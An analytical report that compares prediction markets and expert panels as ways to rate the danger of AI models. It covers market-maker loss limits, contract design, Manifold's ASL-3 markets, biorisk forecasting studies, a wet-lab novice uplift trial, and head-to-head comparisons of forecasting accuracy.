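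The operator usually loses money, but only up to a known limit. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on a newer market maker, gives the loss as $b$ times the logarithm of the true outcome's closing price divided by its opening price. That price approaches $1 as traders become certain but can't exceed it, so the operator in the example can lose at most $100 \ln 10$, or $230.26, if the harm happens, and at most $10.54 if it doesn't. For a market that opens with $n$ equally likely outcomes, the worst case is $b \ln n$, as *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) shows. With the same $b$, the operator of a yes-or-no market that opened at 50% could lose up to $69.31.

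A small $b$ makes a market cheap to run but also makes its price easy to move. With $b = 10$, moving the price from 10% to 20% would cost a trader $1.18. With $b = 10{,}000$, it would cost $1,178, but the operator could lose up to $23,026.

### What a contract on one model must fix

None of this arithmetic helps if traders disagree about what they are betting on. The earlier forecast of a billion-dollar attack, for instance, didn't define what it means for criminals to "use" model X. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) lists five components that such a forecast must specify, and fills them in for a hypothetical OpenAI model called GPT-7. Abaluck, an economist, wrote the list for forecasts that would trigger regulation, but wants those forecasts to be as precise as contracts on Polymarket or Kalshi.

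| Component | Abaluck's example |
| --- | --- |
| Condition | OpenAI gives general access to GPT-7 through its programming interface before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Horizon | By June 1, 2029 |
| Scope | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| Causal role | Access to GPT-7 is a "but-for or substantial contributing factor" |

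The condition describes a deployment as well as a model, as any danger rating should. Abaluck's examples of enhanced safeguards are training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, checking the identity of customers who make high-risk ones, and restricting access by tiers. A real contract would also have to cover the case where OpenAI adopts only one of these. The horizon needs care too, because a release in January 2028 would leave about seventeen months for the harm to occur, while a release on the last permitted day would leave twelve. If two equally dangerous models have different release dates, traders should expect a higher price for the one that has been out longer.

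Causal role is the hardest component to define. A "but-for" cause is one without which the harm would not have happened, so that half of the phrase is close to uplift. The other half, "substantial contributing factor", is a weaker standard. Suppose a group that already has two trained virologists uses GPT-7 to fix a laboratory problem that investigators think the group would have solved a month later anyway. GPT-7 might count as a substantial contributing factor while adding almost no uplift. Traders who read the phrase differently would disagree about the price even if they agreed about every fact.

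### Four tests of a contract

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh want prediction markets on AI's effects on jobs, and they set four requirements for a workable contract. Anyone must be able to check the outcome objectively (verifiability). The data behind it must remain available and be measured the same way for as long as the contract runs (stability). No trader should be able to influence the outcome (robustness to gaming), and enough people must be interested in trading the contract (attention).

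Contracts on single models tend to fail at least one of these tests:

| Contract | Verifiable | Stable | Hard to game | Attracts traders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model helps cause mass deaths | Deaths yes, cause no | Mostly | Mostly | Unknown |
| A company rates a model at a danger level | Usually | No | No | Barely |
| A company releases a model by a date | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Fradkin and colleagues reject any contract that asks what AI caused. One example is whether AI will have caused Cheerios sales to double by 2030, which can't be settled because nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI. The same objection applies to the last line of the GPT-7 example. They propose betting instead on large official statistics, such as employment in a whole occupation. A similar contract for AI danger could use the total cybercrime losses that the FBI reports each year.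 That contract might pass all four tests, but it would not rate any particular model.

If a contract's payout depends on whether an AI model caused a disaster, its writer could name a court or a team of investigators to decide. Traders would then be predicting their finding. An expert panel would still be necessary, but it would meet after the disaster and have far more evidence.

Contracts on company verdicts avoid the causal question but are unstable, because they depend on what a single company chooses to publish. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people estimated whether OpenAI's risk levels would rise during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating from medium to high. That question became void in April 2025, when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework.

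Good rules can limit this damage. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* concerns an OpenAI test of AI research ability. Under its rules, the latest official version counts if OpenAI alters the set of tasks, and the question resolves as ambiguous if OpenAI publishes no results in 2026. Traders know in advance how these cases will be settled, but a market that resolves as ambiguous provides no evidence of how accurate its price was.

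Release dates and company verdicts are also easy to game, because company employees decide the outcome and could trade on it or influence it.

### What people bet on now

Most of the money in markets on single models goes to release dates and rankings. The Information reported that bets on one new OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in a week. These contracts are easy to write. Accrue's *Claude 5 released by…?*, a copy of a Polymarket contract, would resolve to "yes" only if Anthropic made the model available to the general public by the end of 2025. A closed test or a product called Claude 4.5 would not count. Accrue's *Will Anthropic have the top AI model at the end of January* lists $169,000 of trading on Google and $104,000 on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, in a set of contracts on which company would have the top model at the end of January 2026.

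Markets on a model's release date help predict when people will be exposed to it, and markets on its ranking give a rough idea of its ability. Neither kind of market covers safeguards or attackers, so their prices are poor substitutes for danger ratings, no matter how much money traders bet.

More technical contracts attract less money. Orrery's *Will the next Claude Opus model debut at a score* tracked a market in August 2026 on whether Anthropic's next Claude Opus model would debut with a score of at least 1500. The price had risen 13 points in an hour to 83 cents, with $41 of liquidity. Orrery, which collects market data, flags markets with less than $1,000 of liquidity as unreliable.

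Very few people have answered questions about danger levels. Several of these questions are on Metaculus, where people submit probabilities instead of trading, so its figures are forecasts, not prices. *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) asked whether OpenAI would report a High risk from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons by the end of 2025. Nine forecasters put the probability at 40%. A later copy of the question shows 10%. According to Epoch AI, the answer turned out to be yes. *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), on the next level of weapons risk, had three forecasters, and *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) had one.

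Obvious errors can persist in a market with few traders. On Manifold, where people bet play money called mana, five traders priced *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* at 50% for "before H1 2028" and 48% for "before H2 2028". Meeting the earlier deadline also means meeting the later one, so the later one can't be less likely. A trader who could buy Yes on the later deadline for 48 mana and No on the earlier one for 50 would pay 98 for a certain return of at least 100. In a busy market, someone would make that trade within minutes and correct the prices.

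### The ASL-3 market

The best-documented bet on a model's danger level is Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, which asked for an announcement before the end of 2025. On Manifold, the person who writes a question normally also resolves it. This question required a public statement asserting ASL-3 status "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". It used the definition of ASL-3 from Anthropic's original 2023 policy, which covered systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools like search engines and textbooks, or that show low-level autonomous abilities. In April 2025, an earlier copy on Manifold showed 27 traders, a volume of Ṁ1,027 and a price of 72%.

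In May Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it had not applied to any earlier model. But *Activating ASL-3 protections* explained that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy allowed it to use a higher standard without being sure it was necessary, and the company might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

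The market's creator read the announcement and proposed to resolve the market as Yes the next morning unless someone objected. A trader did, pointing out that Anthropic had only failed to rule out the higher level. The creator agreed that this looked like significant hedging and decided to wait for Anthropic's final determination. At that point the market had 36 traders, a total volume of Ṁ1,845 and a price of 89%. Some time after August, *AI and Biological Risk*, an article on when AI might help people make biological weapons, quoted the price at 37%. The surviving copies of the market page show it still open, and it is unclear how the creator finally resolved it.

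The price fell from 89% to 37% after Anthropic's announcement was already public. Traders were by then mostly guessing whether Anthropic would make a firmer statement and how strictly one person would read it. Someone who took these prices as ratings of Anthropic's models would have concluded that the models had become much safer over the summer.

Other Manifold authors had to interpret the same announcement, and they came to different conclusions:

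- Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* had 60 traders and a volume of about Ṁ18,000. Its author, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, had reserved the right to use his own judgement, and the market resolved as Yes on May 23. One trader objected that the protections did not prove the capability. A reply argued that having to deploy ASL-3 precautions is what makes a model ASL-3.
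- Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* had 12 traders. Its author counted Opus 4 provisionally, waited six months in case Anthropic revised its view or someone reported an older qualifying model, and resolved the market in November.
- The author of another market on Manifold, about which kind of danger would first bring an Anthropic model to ASL-3, declined to count Opus 4. In November he or she planned to resolve it on a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, because Anthropic had written that ASL-3 safeguards "were appropriate" for that one.

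Some of this confusion was avoidable. By 2025 Anthropic no longer labeled models ASL-3, so it had little reason to make the statement that the first market required. The ASL-4 market has the same weakness. It closes years after the company's 2026 rewrite of its policy, which deprecated the levels altogether, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Newer questions have more precise wording. In November 2026, FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* gave a 78% chance of such a determination before May 21, 2027. The question resolves Yes only if Anthropic formally states that a model has crossed one of several next-tier thresholds or activates equivalent safeguards, so a repeat of the Opus 4 announcement would clearly count. Anthropic's statement to investors that month did not count because it named no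 model.

Even so, the 78% is a forecast of what Anthropic will announce. FutureSearch based it largely on the company's timetable for new safeguards and risk reports, and listed legal caution among the reasons Anthropic might avoid a formal declaration. The probability could rise because Anthropic brought a report forward, or fall because its lawyers preferred vaguer language, without any change in what the models could do or who could use them. At best, outsiders could use a well-run market on a company's verdict to learn the company's rating early. If that rating was too low, a price that accurately predicted it would be too low as well.

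## How accurate have expert panels been about AI danger?

A danger rating combines a judgement of what a model can do with a judgement of how much harm will follow. Testers can often check the first judgement within months, but the second can go unchecked for decades. Suppose one panel puts the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% if the first panel were right and 86% if the second were, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

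Experts have a track record on AI's abilities but almost none on its harms. Panels underestimated how soon AI would pass difficult tests, but in the best experiment so far they overestimated how much it would help people.

### The biorisk study

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the largest study of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. Both groups estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%.

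The participants then repeated the estimate for several imagined cases in which tests in early 2026 showed that AI had reached a new level of ability. In one case, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures the ability to find and fix problems in laboratory experiments. The median expert's estimate for that case was 1.5%, five times the baseline. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

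Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of their forecasts. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the VCT, while expert virologists average 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

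The study also covered safeguards. In another hypothetical scenario, AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesize live influenza virus, and the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their weights private and protected their models against jailbreaks, and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Compared with the 0.3% baseline, AI would add 0.95 percentage points of risk without these measures and 0.1 points with them. The experts evidently thought that how a model is deployed matters about as much as what it can do, although nobody has tested whether the safeguards would work that well.

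### Test scores rose faster than panels expected

The late forecast for the virology test fits a wider pattern. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They stopped updating their answers on October 31, a month before ChatGPT was released. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts for those 38.

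Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. On AI, experts did better than superforecasters, but still badly. Across three standard benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress AI went on to make, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

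In the same tournament, experts and superforecasters both overestimated progress in climate technology, after underestimating it in AI. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 600,000 and superforecasters 320,000. Superforecasters were closer on both questions, probably because they generally expected less change, a habit that hurt them on AI. These results apply only partly to AI. They show that people can misjudge the pace of a technology in either direction, but forecasting the price of hydrogen is very different from estimating the chance of a disaster.

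Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain, but the median still did not beat extending the trend. This suggests showing a panel the trend line before asking for estimates.

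Newer forecasts have also been too low. Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and some of the gap between forecast and result may be luck.

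In spring 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey ended.

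Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several LEAP forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who sits on the panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most panellists expected a lower score, but AI reached 94% in September. Todd chose which questions to discuss, so this isn't a full scoring of the panel, but nearly all the misses he lists are underestimates.

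Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles at a steady rate, it takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, but many people expect it to rise only from 10% to 12% in that time.

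Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. In the survey about 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecaster expected a FrontierMath score of 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill and one of the tests in the survey most relevant to danger. The median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%. A company that relies on a panel to predict when a model will cross a capability threshold should therefore plan for this to happen earlier than predicted and keep running its own tests.

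### The laboratory trial

A model's high score on a virology test doesn't show that beginners can do virology with its help. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested whether they can in a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to work out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests.

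Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three tasks, or 6.6%. Of the 77 with AI, four did, or 5.2%.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before anyone outside the trial knew them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). This is the closest thing to a test of an expert panel on the danger of actual models. The table gives the median forecasts, and its last two columns show the help that each pair of medians implies, as a difference and as a ratio.

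| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The median forecast of the success rate for people with AI was about five times too high. Superforecasters came closest to both success rates, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. This ranking is uncertain because each group was so small, and Parry and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

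The virologists' main mistake was overestimating how well beginners would do without AI. They expected 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet, perhaps because people who do something every day forget how hard it was to learn. Their forecast of uplift, meaning how much AI would help, was no worse than the other groups'. Measured as a difference in success rates, it was close to the superforecasters' forecast, and measured as a ratio, it was the closest to the trial's result. The comparison is rough, because the difference between two median forecasts is not the same as the median forecast of the difference, but it shows that an expert can be badly wrong about a success rate and still have a reasonable view of uplift.

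The trial was too small to show that AI gave no help. With so few successes in each group, AI could have raised the true success rate by as much as about 7 percentage points. That is well below the 15-point gap between the medians for the whole group and just below the superforecasters' 8 points. There were also signs of a modest benefit, as the group with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and got further through the steps of most tasks. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

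Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The results were very different for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy across a range of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%, and their average score on the VCT from 5% to 28%. A panel that saw only results like these would have had good reason to expect a large effect in the laboratory. The difference between tests and laboratory work probably explains much of why panels underestimated how soon models would do well on tests but overestimated how much they would help in practice. A test score measures what a model knows, but a beginner in a laboratory also needs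 manual skill, the right materials and some way to notice when the model is wrong.

### Verdicts on single models

In the trial, AI made no clear difference to beginners. That result might seem to contradict two decisions from 2025, Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's report of a High biological risk.

A company that says it can't rule out a danger is describing its own uncertainty, and a small trial with a wide margin of error leaves most of that uncertainty in place. The trial also studied beginners and only part of the process of making a virus, while a person with some training might benefit more. Even a much larger trial would have trouble proving such a verdict wrong. "Cannot rule out" is therefore a sensible reason to add safeguards, but nobody can use it to score the people who reached the verdict.

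Ratings of High or Critical are also hard to check. If a company rates a model Critical, adds strong safeguards and no disaster follows, the rating may have been too high or the safeguards may have worked. No panel seems yet to have given a named model a numerical probability of harm that later events could test. The trial shows that outsiders can at least check the part of a rating that concerns the model's abilities, if someone funds the experiment.

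### How a wrong forecast changed the estimates of harm

Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters for the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so even the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median estimate of harm fell by only a tenth of a percentage point, to 0.2%, although most of these people had just learned that they had greatly overestimated how much AI helped beginners.

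That may be reasonable, because beginners with chatbots are only one possible source of an outbreak, and the question also covered laboratory accidents. The forecasters also expected models to improve, although slowly. They predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They did regard such trials as informative. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

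The comparison with the earlier biorisk study is less favorable to the panels. In that study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on the VCT. AI had done so by April 2025, months before Parry and colleagues ran their survey, but their forecasters still gave a median of 0.3%, the same as the first group's estimate without any assumed advance in AI. The second group was made up of different people and had a larger share of superforecasters, but superforecasters in the first study had answered much as the experts did. The second question was also slightly broader, which should have raised the estimates.

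The most likely explanation is that people give too much weight to a single fact when they are asked to imagine it. Once AI has actually passed the test and nothing terrible has happened, they see that many other obstacles remain. If so, the fivefold increase in the biorisk study reflects how experts react to a striking hypothetical more than how much danger the ability adds. The first group may also have been right, and the second may have grown complacent. The data available so far don't show which explanation is correct.

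### Forecasts of catastrophe

Over longer periods the disagreements become much larger. In the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Catastrophe by | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
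| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views, although the participants discussed their reasons for four months and could win prizes for good arguments. In the laboratory study, by contrast, the range of outbreak estimates narrowed noticeably after forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers. New evidence seems to increase agreement within a panel more than further argument does, although a panel can also agree on a wrong estimate.

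The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and their views on long-term risk. Trusting the most accurate forecasters therefore would not settle the dispute.

For questions about the years after 2030, the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants who predicted this well tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe. Hadshar warns against giving this much weight, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

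The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes newer estimates from the LEAP survey of May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on the same scale by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly to 2030, and at 10% if it progressed rapidly. Even the estimate for rapid progress is below the 12% that experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular pace, although AI kept beating experts' forecasts in the four years between. Different people answered in 2026, and the 2022 figure came from only 30 AI experts, so the choice of experts may explain the lower estimates better than anything that happened in between.

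LEAP also asked about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and members of the public said 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Both groups gave a one in four chance that the event, if it happened at all, would come by 2031. That makes the overall chance by then about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

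MIT researchers got much higher numbers from a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, such as fraud, loss of privacy and AI-assisted weapons, rather than individual models. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. The highest figure for a single risk listed in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) is 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. The MIT experts therefore gave one kind of risk a higher chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 than the LEAP experts gave all kinds together by 2031, even though LEAP's threshold was only 50 deaths.

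Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers asked the question and summarized the answers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms. An expert who thinks AI is already wrecking politics could give a high figure without expecting anyone to die. MIT also reports averages, while LEAP reports medians. The MIT study can help decide which dangers deserve attention, but a company could not use its percentages as a starting point for rating a model, because people could not later agree on whether most of the catastrophes had happened.

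LEAP's median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progressed slowly, and to $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. The FBI's next annual figure will show whether the experts were close, but not how dangerous any one model was.

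## Which did better when both judged the same cases?

Researchers have run several tests that gave markets and expert panels the same cases and waited for the outcomes, and in most of them the two methods did about equally well. Those tests covered other subjects, and nobody seems to have published one on the danger of AI models. Using the same cases matters because otherwise one method may look better only because its questions were easier.

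### Three thousand research papers

The largest test was part of SCORE, a programme on the credibility of research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Forecasters judged whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate, meaning that researchers who repeated a study with new data would find the same effect. Mody and colleagues report the results in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*.

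Two teams, Replication Markets and repliCATS, assessed the same 3,000 papers. Replication Markets ran surveys with incentives, then let people trade contracts tied to the replication results. repliCATS ran panels that followed the IDEA protocol and used formulas to combine the panelists' final answers. Both teams were checked against 37 independent replications with samples large enough to detect a real effect reliably.

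| | Markets: median (range) | Panels: median (range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |
| Papers classified correctly | 73% (68–76%) | 68% (59–78%) |

The ranges run from each team's lowest result to its highest and are not margins of error. In the paper, the best result is 78% for the panels and 76% for the markets. The Center for Open Science's press release *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (April 2026) lists these figures in an order that credits 78% to the markets, but the paper is the better authority.

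With 37 cases, the margins of error are wide. The markets judged 27 papers correctly (73%) and the panels 25 (68%), so the markets led by two papers. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 57% to 85% for the markets and 51% to 80% for the panels. If about half of the 37 papers replicated, the interval around an AUC of 0.76 is roughly 0.60 to 0.92.

The markets' lead of two could have come from eight papers on which the methods disagreed, with the markets right about five and the panels about three. If the methods were equally accurate, the markets would still be right about at least five of the eight 36% of the time. Even if markets were five percentage points more accurate and the methods disagreed about one paper in five, researchers would need more than 600 replications to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. SCORE is decent evidence that neither method is much better than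 the other at this task, but it doesn't show which is slightly better.

Both methods probably did better than guessing, which was not guaranteed. Three other SCORE teams built automated systems to make the same predictions, including a prediction market whose traders were bots. According to the Center for Open Science, none of these systems was consistently effective.

### The same people, surveyed and then trading

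In four earlier replication projects, covering 103 findings, researchers first estimated in a survey how likely each finding was to replicate, then traded on the same findings for ten days to two weeks with real money at stake. Market prices were on the right side of 50% for 73% of the findings, and the plain average of the survey answers was for 66%. The markets did better in two of the projects and tied with the surveys in the other two. The surveys had no discussion round and no weighting, so they were a weaker kind of panel than the one in SCORE.

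Neither method corrected for the optimism that most participants shared. The average forecast was a 63% chance of replication in the market and 61% in the survey, but only about half of the findings replicated. The market's predictions of failure were therefore much more reliable (28 of 31 correct) than its predictions of success (47 of 72 correct).

Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found the same optimism in forecasts for a newer set of well-known psychology experiments. The markets predicted that 70% of the 28 would replicate and the surveys predicted 65%, but 16 (57%) did. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, against 0.26 for the surveys. Both correlations are very uncertain, and the surveys' could be zero.

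In that study, trading may have improved the ranking of the experiments but made the overall level of the forecasts slightly less accurate. The difference is small and could be chance, but it matters because a risk threshold depends on the level. If traders and panellists overlook the same thing about AI, trading won't necessarily correct the error.

### Markets against forecasting polls

A prediction poll is a panel open to large numbers of people. Participants submit probabilities, and the organizers score each forecast for accuracy and combine the forecasts with a formula. Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) compared polls with markets in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a poll or a market and collected forecasts on 261 geopolitical events over two seasons of a tournament.

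Market prices beat the plain average of the polls in both seasons. The researchers then gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good track records, and adjusted the combined probability to correct its calibration. With these changes, polls in which people worked in teams beat the market. Their advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions. A danger rating is usually that kind of forecast, since someone has to make it before release and the harm might come a year later.

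The market in that experiment used an order book, which works poorly when few people trade. In *Crowd prediction systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned about 1,300 traders in later seasons of the same tournament to either an order book or a market with Hanson's automated market maker. The automated version was more accurate over 147 questions, especially where there was little trading. A contract on a single AI model might attract a few dozen traders, so it should probably use an automated market maker.

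The final season compared this improved market with team polls on 136 questions. It also compared ordinary forecasters with an elite group, most of whom had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season. The table gives average Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. On this scale, a yes-or-no forecast scores twice what it would under the formula given earlier.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
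| --- | --- | --- |
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team polls | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The polls' small lead could easily be chance, but the elite forecasters' lead of about 21% almost certainly isn't, even though the elite groups were less than a third the size of the ordinary ones. Even a simple average of the elite forecasters' answers beat the full formula applied to everyone else's by 15%. Choosing the right people clearly mattered more than choosing between a market and a poll. The elite forecasters were not assigned to markets or polls at random, so comparing the two methods among them gives weaker evidence than comparing them among ordinary forecasters.

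Doing the same for AI danger is harder. The organizers could learn whom to trust from 346 resolved questions over three earlier seasons, and in the ordinary teams their formula gave the most accurate person about 16 times the weight of a typical one. No similar set of resolved questions exists for catastrophes. Track records from other subjects may not help much either, since they could not settle the dispute over long-term risk in the 2022 tournament.

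The calibration adjustment could do real damage. An average of many people's forecasts tends to be too cautious, because each person knows only part of the evidence, so the formula pushes the average $\bar p$ away from 50%:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\bar{p}^{\,a}}{\bar{p}^{\,a} + (1-\bar{p})^{a}}$$

For the ordinary teams, past results suggested $a = 1.5$. That changes a forecast of 70% only modestly, to 78%, but it cuts a forecast of 2% to 0.3%. If a developer had promised not to release a model with a risk above 1%, an adjustment learned from questions about elections and wars would allow it to release a model that the panel had rated at 2%. Nobody has the data to work out the right value of $a$ for disasters, so a panel on AI danger should leave this step out.

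Evaluators may not need to choose one method. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, asked traders in a geopolitical market to state their probabilities as well as trade. Combining the stated probabilities with the market prices gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the prices alone. The traders evidently had information that the prices did not fully reflect.

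In a newer comparison, a selected panel did better than a real-money market, though the company that sells the panel's forecasts published the result. That company, Good Judgment, compared its superforecasters' predictions for 16 US Senate races with Polymarket's prices the day before the November 2026 election. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat would win an undecided race in Alaska. Iowa, Ohio and Michigan account for roughly three quarters of the gap. In all three, the superforecasters gave the Democrat better odds than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. A single national swing could explain all three results, so the 16 races amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests.

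### AI forecasters

In October 2025, superforecasters still led every AI model on ForecastBench, a test that scores forecasts of real events, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

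Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that comparison made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

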